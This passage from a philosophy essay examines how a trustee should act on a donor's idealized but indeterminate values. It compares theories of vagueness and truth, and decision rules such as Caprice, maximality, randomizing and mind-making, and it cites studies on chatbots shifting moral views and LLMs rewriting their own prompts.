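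In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Real people may not be guaranteed to reach an equilibrium at all. A participant in a 2013 forum discussion, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, suggests that a person might wander indefinitely between several sets of views as she goes back over the same arguments. If Ana were like this, "what she would want after enough reflection" would not describe any state she ever reaches.

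### Reflection in different company

Some recent experiments resemble Ana's evenings with her friends. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they randomly assigned each person to discuss the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One bot argued from *deontological* principles, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results. The other argued from *utilitarian* principles, which hold that the best act is the one that produces the most well-being. Two weeks after the discussions, the participants judged the dilemmas again without a chatbot.

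The groups were nearly identical at the start. After the conversations, those who had talked to the deontological bot had moved towards deontology and those who had talked to the utilitarian bot towards utilitarianism. The groups then differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a similar lasting effect in a smaller study at the University of Hong Kong, with 53 participants, 47 of whom returned for a follow-up. According to the paper, only longer studies could show whether such changes last for months or years.

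Lyu and colleagues show that similar people can move toward different views depending on whom they reflect with. But each bot was told to argue for one side, and many would call that persuasion and rule out both paths of reflection as distorted. Ana's friends had no instructions, though they all liked their music teacher. A better test would have people reflect with varied, honest companions who disagree with each other, and then compare the views they reach.

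Language models can repeat a process from exactly the same starting point, which people can't. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools for rewriting their own *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Every run began with an empty prompt, which the model could revise and test until it declared that it was finished. There were three conditions, in which a model could do as it liked, try to make itself happier, or try to make itself better. Each model did three runs in each condition, for 54 runs in all.

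Stroganov uses "convergence" to mean that a model stops revising its prompt, not that it reaches the same result each time. Two Claude models stopped in all 18 runs. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine, and one run was still going after 101 versions of its prompt. Although GPT-4o's prompts kept changing, a judge comparing answers produced under successive versions couldn't reliably tell which was better in any of 20 comparisons.

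Even runs that stop can produce different results. Grok-4 finished all three of its attempts to make itself happier. In one, it kept describing itself as Grok, an AI made by xAI. In another, it kept the name but dropped its references to science fiction. In the third, it renamed itself Lumen, "an AI of serene joy and resilient harmony". The value words varied less than these self-descriptions, with honesty, clarity and curiosity recurring across all six models. Stroganov notes that the study measures the content of the prompts, which may differ from how the models behave.

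Agreement between models is also hard to interpret. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models reasoned about ethics in broadly similar ways, emphasizing harm prevention, fairness and human welfare. It suggests that some shared features of their style come from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. Their moral agreement could come from post-training too. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models made more utilitarian judgments about moral scenarios after discussing them in groups than when reflecting alone. If so, a study that used only solo reflection could find strong agreement that would change once the models talked to each other.

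### What would favour each reading

Ana's two idealizations could disagree because one of them went wrong, as Michael Smith's convergence claim would imply. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that no procedure is privileged.

Agreement also doesn't show that an answer is right. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants to choose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. When the options described how many people would "die", 79% of the philosophers chose the risky response. When equivalent options described how many would "be saved", 32% did. A clear majority agreed under each wording, but they chose opposite responses. Someone who had tested only one wording would have found agreement and might have taken it as evidence that the majority was right.

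In some fields we can check whether reflection leads to the truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links reflective equilibrium in language models to more accurate and truthful answers, both in theory and in experiments. But checking accuracy requires an independent answer to compare with, and the dispute is over whether one exists for what Ana would have wanted.

Suppose, though, that we could run the earlier test of repeating Ana's reflection many times, and then let the resulting Anas meet.

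| Result | Reading it favours | How another reading could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The runs end apart, but once the Anas compare notes, they all identify the same runs as mistaken | Uncertainty | A shared bias, such as a taste for the more dramatic story, could produce the agreement |
| The runs end apart, and the Anas compare notes, find no mistake and keep their different views | Indeterminacy | One of them could still be right in a way that nobody can discover, or "better" could require agreement between all of them, which would leave a gap |
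| Every run ends with an Ana who understands both gifts and ranks neither above the other, even after a small bonus | Gap | She might have a view that she can't express, or her own comparison of the gifts might be vague |

The meeting matters because Freivogel's agents, like both groups in Lyu and colleagues' study, never learn that others reached different conclusions by a different route. Freivogel notes that known disagreement can upset an equilibrium and lead to further revision. If the Anas came to agree after comparing notes, their earlier disagreement would have come from stopping too soon. But their agreement would support the uncertainty reading only if they had found errors in their reasoning, not if they had given way to the most eloquent Ana.

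The epistemicist and the supervaluationist both expect that people could reflect without error and still disagree, so neither the second result nor more runs would help the trustee decide between their views.

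## What to believe about an unsettled question

Suppose the trustee decides that neither of Ana's idealized selves made a mistake, and that it is indeterminate whether she would prefer the reserve. He still has to decide how confident to be that she would. If he should be half confident, he can put 0.5 into the formula for expected value, and he should then make the same gifts under the indeterminacy reading as under the uncertainty reading. Williams reports little consensus even on the simple question of what attitude to take to a claim you know is indeterminate.

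He illustrates the problem with another choice for Alpha, who enters a cabinet that makes it indeterminate whether she is Omega, the person who steps out. In this version, Alpha cares only about herself. If she gives up a party before she goes in, a broker will make Omega rich.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |

If the cabinet were only a gamble, Alpha would have an even chance of coming out unharmed and an even chance of being replaced by someone else. Investing would then have an expected value of 0 and rejecting the investment an expected value of −40, so she should invest. Williams assumes that the same four values apply in the original cabinet, but there are no chances to weight them by, so Alpha can calculate an average only if something else supplies the weights.

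### Ordinary uncertainty

Barnes and Cameron's theory of the open future, which builds on one by Barnes and Williams, would let the trustee be half confident. On their view, a commuter can be 30% confident that floods will stop tomorrow's trains even if nothing yet settles whether they will. If this also holds for Ana's idealized values, the trustee can average over the two idealizations as before, and he has to choose School-plus, which comes with a free summer concert.

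But the oddity Williams noticed in epistemicism remains, because wondering, hoping and gathering evidence seem out of place once you know there is no fact to find. The problem is smaller for the trains, because the commuter can wait and see, whereas nobody will ever idealize Ana. The trustee could sensibly read her letters if he were unsure whether the matter was indeterminate, but if he were sure it was, it is hard to say what he would be looking for.

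Williamson challenges supervaluationists to explain how their view differs from epistemicism, and Hartry Field suggests answering that indeterminacy and ignorance call for different attitudes. Williams's reservation is that Barnes and Cameron can't give this answer, because on their account both call for the same attitude.

*Indeterminacy and Triviality* starts from the principle that if you are certain of a claim, you should be certain that it is determinately true. Otherwise you would be willing to bet at any odds on a claim you thought might not be determinately true, which seems strange. The paper argues that this principle and some minimal assumptions lead to a puzzle.

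The trustee can face a puzzle of this kind. Suppose he is half confident that Ana would prefer the reserve and certain that the matter is indeterminate. If he updated on the claim that she would prefer it, he would become certain of that claim, and the principle would require him to be certain that it was determinately true. But he started out certain that it was not, and ordinary updating never overturns a certainty. The same problem would arise if he updated on the claim that she would not prefer it. So he can't give any credence to the matter being indeterminate and her preferring the reserve, or to its being indeterminate and her not preferring it. By the ordinary rules of probability, he then can't give any credence to the matter being indeterminate.

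He could reply that nobody could learn such a thing about Ana, so he will never have to update on it. He could also drop the principle, or change the rules of probability as Field does.

### Rejecting both sides

Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, imagines a man named Joe who is borderline rich. We know so much about his finances that no further information would help us decide whether he is rich. Epistemicists think there is still a fact about whether he is, a view Field finds "beyond belief". He thinks they confuse questions we can't answer with questions that have no factual answer. Certain details of the inside of a black hole are an example of the first kind, since physics may prevent us from ever learning them, but we still think they exist.

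Field nevertheless keeps classical logic, so he accepts that Joe is either rich or not rich, and he has to explain why it is misguided to speculate about which. He thinks it would be feeble simply to stipulate that speculation about indeterminate questions is misguided. Instead, he defines a person's degree of belief in a claim as the probability that the claim is determinately true.

Suppose the trustee is unsure whether Ana's letters settle the matter. Leaving aside ties, he might assign these probabilities:

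- 0.2 that she would determinately prefer the reserve,
- 0.1 that she would determinately prefer the school,
- 0.7 that it is indeterminate which she would prefer.

His degree of belief is then 0.2 that she would prefer the reserve and 0.1 that she would prefer the school. These add up to only 0.3, and the missing 0.7 measures how far he regards the question as indeterminate. He is still certain that she would prefer one or the other, because that is determinately true. If he becomes sure that the question is indeterminate, the two degrees of belief fall to 0, but this certainty remains. If he becomes sure that it is determinate, his degrees of belief obey the ordinary rules of probability.

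These rules avoid the puzzle about certainty because the trustee's confidence in a claim always equals his confidence that it is determinately true. They also let him treat an indeterminate question differently from one he merely can't answer. He can divide his confidence between the possible answers about the black hole, but he declines to do so about Ana.

People who believe in *truth-value gaps* also reject both sides, because they think an indeterminate claim is neither true nor false. (A gap in Ana's ranking is different, since it would make "she would prefer the reserve" false.) Derek Parfit suggests that we can't assume a borderline bald man is either bald or not bald. Other gap theorists, including supervaluationists who equate truth with determinate truth, still accept that he is one or the other. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future*, by Williams, calls this combination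 of views "Aristotelianism". If belief aims at truth, a gap theorist who knows that a claim is indeterminate should have no confidence in it or in its negation.

The view that we should reject both sides of an indeterminate question is hard to accept when the question is about the future. Suppose a coin is in the air and it is indeterminate how it will land. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, points out that on this view we should have no confidence that the coin will land heads and none that it will land tails. Almost everyone has some confidence in each. The trustee could reject both sides about Ana but not about the coin, but he would have to give up the idea that indeterminacy always calls for the same attitude.

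Rejection also leaves him without weights for an average. If he assigns 0 to each idealization, the formula gives every option a value of 0, including Nothing.

### Gluts and degrees of truth

Supervaluationists who agree about every sharpening can still disagree about what to believe. Williams traces their disagreement to different views of truth. He takes the truth value of a claim to be the confidence a perfectly accurate believer would have in it. On this view, Ana's two sharpenings allow four answers.

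| When a claim is true | Status of "She would prefer the reserve" | Right confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| When it is true on every sharpening | Neither true nor false | 0 |
| When it is true on at least one sharpening | Both true and false | 1 |
| To a degree equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is true | Half true | 0.5 |
| When it is true on the correct sharpening, though nothing settles which one that is | Indeterminate whether it is true | Indeterminate whether it is 1 or 0 |

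In the second row, the claim has a *truth-value glut*. Dominic Hyde and Graham Priest have defended theories of this kind. On Hyde's version, the trustee should fully believe both that Ana would prefer the reserve and that she would not. He need not believe the conjunction of these claims, because it is false on every sharpening. But if he funds the reserve, he must believe both that he chose rightly and that he chose wrongly.

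The four views also differ about desire. In an example from Dorothy Edgington, a "pepple" is half pear and half apple, and the question is how far your feelings about eating pepples should affect how much you want to eat an apple. Williams works out that they should have no effect if the gap view is right, count at least as much as your feelings about clear cases of apples if the glut view is right, and count in proportion to how far a pepple is an apple if the degree view is right. On the view in the last row, it is indeterminate whether they count.

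The degree view implies a clear choice for Alpha. Parfit thinks she should care about Omega in proportion to the psychological connections between them, such as shared memories and plans. If the degree of connection is 0.7, investing is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−100) = 40 and rejecting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−90) = −20, so she should invest. On David Lewis's theory of persons, "Alpha is Omega" is true to the same degree. Williams argues that if Alpha cares only about herself and Parfit's numbers are right, her confidence that she is Omega has to match the degree to which that is true.

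If so, whether she should invest depends on how much the riches are worth. Investing means giving up a party worth 10, so at a degree of 0.7 the riches have to be worth more than about 14. Many people would find such a threshold sensible, but Williams argues that anyone who accepts one and thinks that one's own survival is what matters has to give up the idea that every claim is either true or false.

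Degrees of truth also make cutoffs easier to accept. If we had to be half confident in every indeterminate claim, we would have to be half confident that the cutoff for red falls between two patches that look exactly alike, which seems absurd. If there are a thousand equally good places for the cutoff, the degree theorist gives each a confidence of only 0.001, though she is still certain that it falls somewhere.

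Someone can also be uncertain about a claim's degree of truth. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2017) discusses Nicholas J. J. Smith's proposal that a degree of belief is an *expected truth value*. Suppose the trustee thinks there is a 60% chance that "Ana would prefer the reserve" is true to degree 0.8 and a 40% chance that it is true to degree 0.3. On this account, his degree of belief should be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

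If he matches his confidence to the degrees of truth in Ana's original case, he gets the same averages as someone who is unsure which extrapolation is correct, and has to choose School-plus over Reserve. But these weights depend on how finely we divide the idealizations. If we counted the long weekend with friends and the year of dinners separately, he would have to fund the school even without the concert.

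### Unsettled beliefs

On the view in the last row of the table, if the trustee believes that Ana would prefer the reserve, it is indeterminate whether his belief is accurate.

Cian Dorr and Michael Caie hold that his belief should be indeterminate too, so that there is no settled fact about whether he believes that she would prefer the reserve. For example, he might believe it on the sharpening where it is true and disbelieve it on the other, which would make his beliefs accurate on both.

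Williams doubts that this follows from the aim of accuracy. "It is indeterminate what he ought to believe" is different from "he ought to have an indeterminate belief". Suppose the trustee simply believes that Ana would prefer the reserve. By the standard of accuracy, it is indeterminate whether he ought to believe this, but Dorr and Caie have to say that he determinately ought not to.

Susanna Rinard uses indeterminate belief to interpret imprecise credences. Her rule for acting on such beliefs doesn't help the trustee because, according to Williams, it implies only that what the trustee should do in a case like this is indeterminate. Williams's own proposal, that agents make a groundless judgement and keep to it, is meant to give advice in such cases.

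Stephen Schiffer thinks that vagueness produces its own kind of partial belief, *vagueness-related partial belief*, which is governed by different norms from the ordinary kind. If you are half confident that each of two unrelated coins landed heads, you should be only a quarter confident that both did. But if a man is borderline bald and borderline tall, and you half believe each claim in Schiffer's sense, you can half believe that he is both. This would explain why the trustee can feel pulled halfway towards "she would prefer the reserve" without wondering whether it is true. It doesn't tell him whether to use 0.5 as a weight in an expected value, since those weights must behave like probabilities and, on this account, his partial beliefs don't.

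### The bower bird

The choice of a theory of truth can also affect what a person's duties and values require. Williams illustrates this with a bower bird, which loves blue things. Suppose the value of an outcome for the bird is the number of blue things in it. We can state this rule in two ways:

- *The plain rule:* count the things that are blue.
- *The truth rule:* count the things of which it is true that they are blue.

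In classical logic, the two rules always give the same number, because "this is blue" is true exactly when the thing is blue. Gap theorists have to deny that this link always holds. Suppose it is neither true that a fork is blue nor true that it isn't. The link would then imply both that the fork is not blue and that it is not the case that the fork is not blue, which is a contradiction. Without the link, the two rules can give different numbers.

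Suppose there are ten blue things. A bird can peck right to create one clearly blue object, peck left to create two objects of the same borderline shade, or do nothing.

| Rule | Peck right | Peck left | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | 11 | Unsettled: 10 or 12 | 10 |
| Truth rule, with gaps | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Truth rule, with gluts | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Add up degrees of blueness, if each new object is blue to degree 0.6 | 11 | 11.2 | 10 |
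| Add up degrees of blueness, if each new object is blue to degree 0.4 | 11 | 10.8 | 10 |

Only the plain rule leaves unsettled what the bird should do. Under the other rules, "blue" is still vague, but its vagueness doesn't make the choice indeterminate.

Suppose Ana's only instruction to her trustee was not to make any gift she would like less than leaving the money alone. On the plain reading, it is indeterminate whether Reserve breaks the instruction, and the same is true of School. On the truth reading, the trustee must avoid a gift if it is *true* that she would like it less. A trustee who is a gap theorist could make either gift, since this isn't true of either. A glut theorist could make neither, since it is true of both, and would have to choose between Split and Nothing.

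Someone who favours the truth reading would have to explain why it expresses what Ana meant. Williams also notes that this way of avoiding indeterminacy doesn't extend naturally to cases where nothing settles how to weigh one good against another. Whether Ana would care more about the land or the lessons is such a case.

### The spoon and the fork

So the trustee still needs advice for cases where it is indeterminate what he ought to do. If his duty is to fund whatever Ana would most want, it is indeterminate whether he may fund the reserve and whether he may fund the school.

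For a gap theorist, neither gift is truly permissible and neither is truly impermissible. If she allowed only what was truly permissible, she would have to tell the trustee to fund neither, which he cannot do. So she does better to forbid only what is truly impermissible. A glut theorist, who thinks each gift is both truly permissible and truly impermissible, does better to allow whatever is truly permissible. Both therefore let him fund either gift, and both think he may still choose Reserve if the school offers the concert.

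Williams then describes a case that this advice handles badly. You have promised to bring the bower bird something blue. You can bring a blue plastic spoon, which clearly keeps the promise, or a greenish-blue plastic fork, which only arguably does. Surely you should bring the spoon, but the gap and glut theorists' rules allow either. If they change their rules to exclude the fork, the new rules forbid both options when the choice is between the fork and a red knife, even though you should then bring the fork.

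| Rule | Blue spoon or greenish-blue fork | Greenish-blue fork or red knife |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps: forbid only what is truly impermissible | Either | Fork |
| Gluts: allow whatever is truly permissible | Either | Fork |
| Gaps: allow only what is truly permissible | Spoon | Neither |
| Gluts: forbid whatever is truly impermissible | Spoon | Neither |
| Degrees: choose what is permissible to the highest degree | Spoon | Fork |

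Ana's instruction, read plainly, raises the same problem. Split clearly follows it, because both idealized Anas prefer Split to Nothing. Reserve and School only arguably follow it. If the trustee had no other guidance, he should surely split the money, but the gap and glut theorists would let him make any of the three gifts.

The degree theorist gets this right. It is fully true that Split is permissible, but only half true that Reserve is, and only half true that School is. Williams thinks degree theorists have the best account of choice among those who depart from classical logic or semantics.

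But their rule has a weakness. Suppose again that the trustee's duty is to fund what Ana would most want, and that both idealized Anas would value Split at 8. Neither would rank Split first, so it is permissible to degree 0 and the rule excludes it. Williams notes that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, to choose the option most likely to be permissible, is known to be wrong. Suppose a doctor has three drugs. The first would certainly relieve most of a patient's symptoms. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and one would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should give him the first drug, even though she knows it isn't the best one.

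A degree theorist could avoid this by weighting the values by degrees of truth, as Alpha does with her investment. The trustee would then split the money, but he would also have to choose School-plus over Reserve in the earlier case. Ranking the gifts by how true it is that each is permissible instead leaves Reserve and School-plus tied. So a degree theorist who thinks the concert shouldn't settle the matter has a reason to rank by permissibility, and one who thinks the trustee should split the money when Split is worth 8 has a reason to average the values.

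## Rules for a single choice when values are indeterminate

A trustee who won't put weights on Ana's two idealizations, whether probabilities or degrees of truth, can still use both columns of her table. Several rules turn such a set of rankings directly into advice. Most come from work on imprecise credences, where the set contains probabilities instead of idealizations. One requires the trustee to split the money, and another forbids it.

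| Option | Idealization 1 | Idealization 2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| School | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Split | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Better than doing nothing on every sharpening

The most cautious rule lets the trustee act on an option only if it is better than doing nothing on every sharpening. If no option passes, he does nothing. Split passes, with 4 against 1 for doing nothing in both columns. Reserve fails on Idealization 2 and School fails on Idealization 1, so he chooses Split.

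The rule is appealing because Ana would determinately prefer the result to inaction, so neither idealized Ana could complain that the trustee had meddled. Yudkowsky has a similar motive for proposing that an AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere.

But the advice depends on what happens if the trustee does nothing. Suppose a standing order will send all the money to the reserve unless he intervenes. Doing nothing is then worth 10 on Idealization 1 and 0 on Idealization 2. Neither Split nor School is better than doing nothing on Idealization 1, so he has to let the reserve have all the money. If the standing order had named the school, he would have had to let the school have it all. Ana's idealized values are the same in both cases, and it is hard to see why his choice should depend on an old bank instruction.

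The rule also doesn't choose among the options that pass. Paying a lawyer half the money to divide the other half might be worth 2 in both columns, so it would pass too. Fewer options pass as we admit more idealizations. A single idealization in which Ana came to despise divided gifts would block Split, however highly she valued it in all the others.

### Caprice

Most rules for sets of rankings accept a dominance principle, on which an option is impermissible if it isn't best on any sharpening. *Caprice* adds the converse, so an option is permissible if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. Brian Weatherson named the rule, and in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* he argues that the earlier proposals for extending expected value to sets of probabilities were incoherent. For a single choice, Caprice is the same test as Isaac Levi's *E-admissibility*. Weirich (2021),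 in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, defends a similarly permissive principle for people whose probabilities and values are both imprecise.

Reserve is best on Idealization 1 and School is best on Idealization 2, so Caprice permits both. It forbids Split and Nothing, which are best on neither.

Williams proposes Caprice for Alpha's choice of whether to invest so that Omega will be rich. Investing is worth 100 if she is Omega and −100 if she isn't, and rejecting the investment is worth 10 or −90. The values are built from −100 for her life until she enters the cabinet, 100 for the years afterwards, 100 for the riches, and 10 for the party she misses if she invests. If the cabinet were a fair gamble, investing would have the higher average. In the indeterminate version, investing is best on the sharpening where she is Omega and rejecting is best on the one where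 she isn't, so Caprice permits either.

To compare different kinds of advice, Williams imagines repeating Alpha's choice many times, using duplicates of her or wiping her memory in between, and varying the size of the riches. She might always invest, always refuse, invest only if the riches exceed some threshold, or invest on some occasions and refuse on others even when the riches are the same. He calls this last pattern *inconstant*.

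He argues for inconstancy by eliminating the alternatives. Suppose that what matters in survival is being the same person. If Alpha always refuses to invest, she gives no weight to Omega's interests, which makes sense only if Omega is someone else. She would then be treating indeterminate survival as death, and if she always invested, she would be treating it as ordinary survival. A threshold makes sense for someone who is ignorant of a fact or who believes in degrees of truth. Someone who rejects both epistemicism and degrees of truth is left with only inconstancy.

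Williams presents this as a sketch of why inconstancy is worth exploring. The argument depends on the assumption about survival, which Parfit rejects. A parallel argument applies to the trustee. If he would fund the reserve on every repetition, even when the school offered a bonus of 9, he would be acting as if Ana determinately wanted the reserve. That is a reason to doubt that he must fund the reserve every time, but not a reason to forbid him from splitting the money.

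### No compromise

Caprice forbids Split when it is worth 4, and would still forbid it if it were worth 9.9 on both idealizations. The trustee would then have to make a gift worth 0 on one idealization to gain a tenth of a point on the other.

Williams accepts consequences like this. In his example, a patient is borderline between life and death, and a doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. Money spent on a dead patient could have helped someone else. The following numbers are invented to fit the example.

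| Treatment | Patient is alive | Patient is dead | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A doctor who is merely uncertain whether the patient is alive should give the mediocre treatment. If it is instead indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Caprice forbids the mediocre treatment because it is best on neither sharpening, so the doctor has to choose between the excellent treatment and no treatment.

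The defence is that a hedge protects against a risk, and here there is no risk. If it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, there isn't some chance that he is alive for the doctor to hedge against, and the mediocre treatment is wrong however the matter is settled. But someone may choose that treatment because she thinks an option that is nearly best on every sharpening is better supported than one that is best on some and terrible on others, not because she wants to reduce risk. Caprice can't take account of this because it depends only on which option is best on each sharpening, not on how much better it is.

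Levi's theory permits more compromises because he requires his sets to be *convex*, meaning that if a set contains two members, it also contains every weighted average of them. Suppose we add every weighted average of Ana's two columns to the set. If Split were worth 8, it would become permissible, because it would be best whenever the weight on Idealization 1 was between 0.2 and 0.8. At its original value of 4, Split would remain impermissible, because at every weight either Reserve or School averages at least 5.

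Williams thinks it would be "utterly ad hoc" to add the averages to a set that comes from indeterminacy. In Ana's case, an average of the two columns would represent values she wouldn't reach by either procedure. There might be further admissible idealizations in between, such as one where some friends arrive before she has all the facts. If Split came out best on one of those, Caprice would permit it. So whether the trustee may compromise depends on whether any idealized Ana would want him to.

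### Maximality

*Maximality* permits an option unless a single alternative is better on every sharpening. The forum question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* states a version for imprecise probabilities, in which you prefer A to B exactly when A has the higher expected value on every probability in your set, and you may choose an option unless you prefer another to it. The post traces the rule to Sen (1970).

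For Ana, maximality permits Reserve, School and Split. Reserve is better than Split on Idealization 1 and School is better on Idealization 2, but neither is better than Split on both. Maximality forbids only Nothing, because Split is better than Nothing on both. If Split weren't available, maximality would permit Nothing too.

Maximality permits everything that Caprice permits, because if an option is best on some sharpening, no alternative is better on every sharpening. The rules can disagree only when there are at least three options and one of them, like Split, is a compromise. Alpha has only two options, so Alpha's choice can't help us decide which rule is right.

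Maximality is a natural rule on the version of the gap reading that counts an option as better for Ana only if it is better on both idealizations. Under this rule, the trustee may choose any option unless a better one is available. Split and Reserve are unranked, so he may split the money.

The rule is harder to defend on the indeterminacy reading. It is determinate that Ana's first choice is either Reserve or School, although nothing settles which. A trustee who splits the money can therefore be certain he passed over something she would prefer. He can reply that nobody can name the better gift, so nobody can tell him what he should have done instead. But the same reply could be used to defend some very poor compromises, since maximality would permit Split even if it were worth only 1.5.

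### The best worst case

The trustee could instead find each option's lowest value on any sharpening and choose the option for which that value is highest. The lowest value is 0 for Reserve and School, 1 for Nothing and 4 for Split, so by this rule he should split the money.

This guarantee can require giving up a lot. If Reserve were worth 1,000 on Idealization 1 and 3.9 on Idealization 2, the rule would still select Split. It would also require Alpha to refuse the investment, because −90 is better than −100. She would have to refuse however rich Omega would become, and so would treat indeterminate survival exactly as she would treat death.

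The rule also requires the idealizations to share a zero point. Adding 5 to every value in the first column doesn't change the gaps between the options, so it doesn't affect which has the highest expected value. But the lowest values become 0 for Reserve, 5 for School, 4 for Split and 1 for Nothing, so the rule chooses School. To use the rule, the trustee would have to know how satisfied one idealized Ana would be compared with the other, and it is doubtful that he could learn this through reflection.

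Roughly, Levi first discards options that aren't E-admissible and only then compares worst cases, choosing the remaining option whose worst case is best. If we use only Ana's two columns, the first step discards Split, even though it guarantees 4. Reserve and School both have a worst case of 0, so the trustee may fund either.

Suppose the school then adds the summer concert, so that School-plus is worth 1 on Idealization 1 and 11 on Idealization 2. Levi's second step selects School-plus, because its worst case is 1 and Reserve's is 0. Someone who thinks a concert shouldn't settle the choice must therefore reject the second step, or at least deny that it is required.

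Williams suggests that the second step could describe what it takes to avoid a particular criticism, such as recklessness, while Caprice alone determines what is permissible. Funding the reserve after the school has offered the concert would then be permissible but a little reckless. Other rules for choosing among the permissible options could correspond to other criticisms, such as bias or excessive caution.

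### Choosing at random and tossing a coin

Caprice leaves Alpha free to invest or refuse, but it doesn't explain why her choices would vary. She could act on the same sharpening every time, or adopt a threshold, without breaking the rule. Williams therefore adds *Randomize*, under which an agent chooses at random, giving each option a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. The trustee would fund the reserve or the school, each with probability 0.5.

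Randomize gives plausible results for vague words. Suppose that calling a patch "red" is worth 1 if the patch is red and −1 if it isn't, and the reverse for "not red". With the four sharpenings of the colour patches described earlier, people following Randomize should call patch 2 red three times out of four and patch 4 red one time out of four. In a series of a thousand patches, if someone asks whether a particular borderline patch is the last red one, they should almost always say no. This fits the way people reject each proposed cutoff, even if they accept that there must be one somewhere.

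But Randomize has the same difficulty as degrees of truth, since the trustee's chances depend on how finely we divide the idealizations. It also isn't obvious what someone does wrong by acting on either sharpening without matching his chances to the shares. Randomize predicts the pattern Williams set out to explain, but that supports it only as far as the case for inconstancy does.

Choosing at random means picking an option without having been disposed beforehand to pick that one. It is a way of choosing, as choosing quickly is, and is easy to confuse with *choosing to randomize*, which means picking an extra option, such as a coin toss, and letting it decide. Williams illustrates the difference with someone who can't decide between two equally good cupcakes. It is sensible to tell her to pick one at random, but it would be odd to mean by this that she should toss a coin. Tossing the coin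 is exactly as good as taking either cupcake, so she would still face a tie, now between three options.

Suppose the trustee can toss a fair coin, funding the reserve if it lands heads and the school if it lands tails. On each idealization, the toss is equally likely to produce a gift worth 10 or one worth 0, so its expected value is 5. This is better than Split on both idealizations, so maximality no longer permits Split. It does permit the toss, because neither Reserve nor School is better than the toss on both.

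Caprice forbids the toss, because on each idealization a direct gift worth 10 is better. Williams shows that Caprice also forbids a toss in Alpha's case. Suppose she gets a small payment worth 1 for letting a coin decide whether she invests. On the sharpening where she is Omega, the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, while investing directly is worth 100. On the other sharpening, the toss is worth −94, while refusing directly is worth −90. Tossing the coin is not the best option on either sharpening, so it is impermissible.

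So the trustee may choose between the gifts at random but may not toss a coin, although both procedures give the same chances of the same gifts. Someone who cares only about where Ana's money goes will find this hard to accept. Williams calls this bias towards deciding for oneself "both intriguing and puzzling", and says that he knows of no argument that it is mistaken. He explains that someone who picks the reserve takes a side on the unsettled question, while someone who tosses the coin is trying to stay neutral. This difference matters if taking a side commits the trustee in later choices, but it is much less clear why it should matter if he will never make another choice that bears on the question.

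The toss also creates a problem for maximality. A coin is almost always available, so the trustee could almost never split the money when Split is worth 4. If Split is worth more than 5, no toss is better on both idealizations, since a toss with chance *q* of funding the reserve is worth 10*q* on Idealization 1 and 10(1 − *q*) on Idealization 2, and these can't both exceed 5. A defender of maximality may welcome this result, because it rules out poor compromises and keeps good ones. With convex sets, Caprice also forbids a compromise worth less than 5 and permits one worth more than 5.

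### Making up one's mind

In *mind-making*, the agent makes a groundless judgement about the indeterminate question and then keeps to it. If it is indeterminate whether what you said to Mary at the party was a promise to vote for her, you have to make up your mind. Williams holds that if you decide to vote for her, you also judge that words like those count as a promise, and you resolve to act accordingly on later occasions. This is a stronger commitment than picking one of two equally good cupcakes, which gives you no reason to think the other was worse.

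On his test, a choice is permissible, in the sense that should guide someone who has to act, unless it is determinately impermissible. It is indeterminate whether voting for Mary is permissible, and the same is true of voting for her rival, so you may vote for either.

Williams defends the test by asking who could criticize you. Suppose you vote for the rival, and someone says that you did wrong. She is assuming that you made a promise, which is indeterminate. She could equally well have judged that you made none, and then she would have had no complaint. Anyone who stays neutral on whether you promised has no basis for criticizing you. Williams compares this to an act that the law doesn't punish, whether or not it is still illegal. The choice isn't determinately right, but it is immune from neutral criticism, unlike a determinately wrong choice.

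Gap and glut theorists can't defend their rules this way, because their existing beliefs about either choice give a critic something to object to.

The test seems to allow too much when one option is clearly fine. If you have promised the bower bird something blue, the test lets you bring either the blue spoon or the greenish-blue fork, since bringing the fork isn't determinately wrong. Williams agrees that both are permissible, but thinks a good agent would still bring the spoon. Judging that the fork counts as blue would be groundless and so unreliable, and unreliability is a fault in an agent even when the act turns out well, just as an unreliable coffee machine can make an excellent cup. A good agent therefore avoids groundless judgements when she can. If her only alternative to the fork is a red knife, she brings the fork and accepts the angst that comes with it.

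For the trustee, the result depends on what he is supposed to do for Ana.

- If his duty is to fund whatever she would most want, funding the reserve and funding the school are both permissible. Splitting the money is determinately wrong, as under Caprice.
- If his only duty is to avoid any gift she would like less than leaving the money alone, no gift is determinately wrong. Splitting the money is determinately permissible, and a good trustee would prefer it to either large gift.

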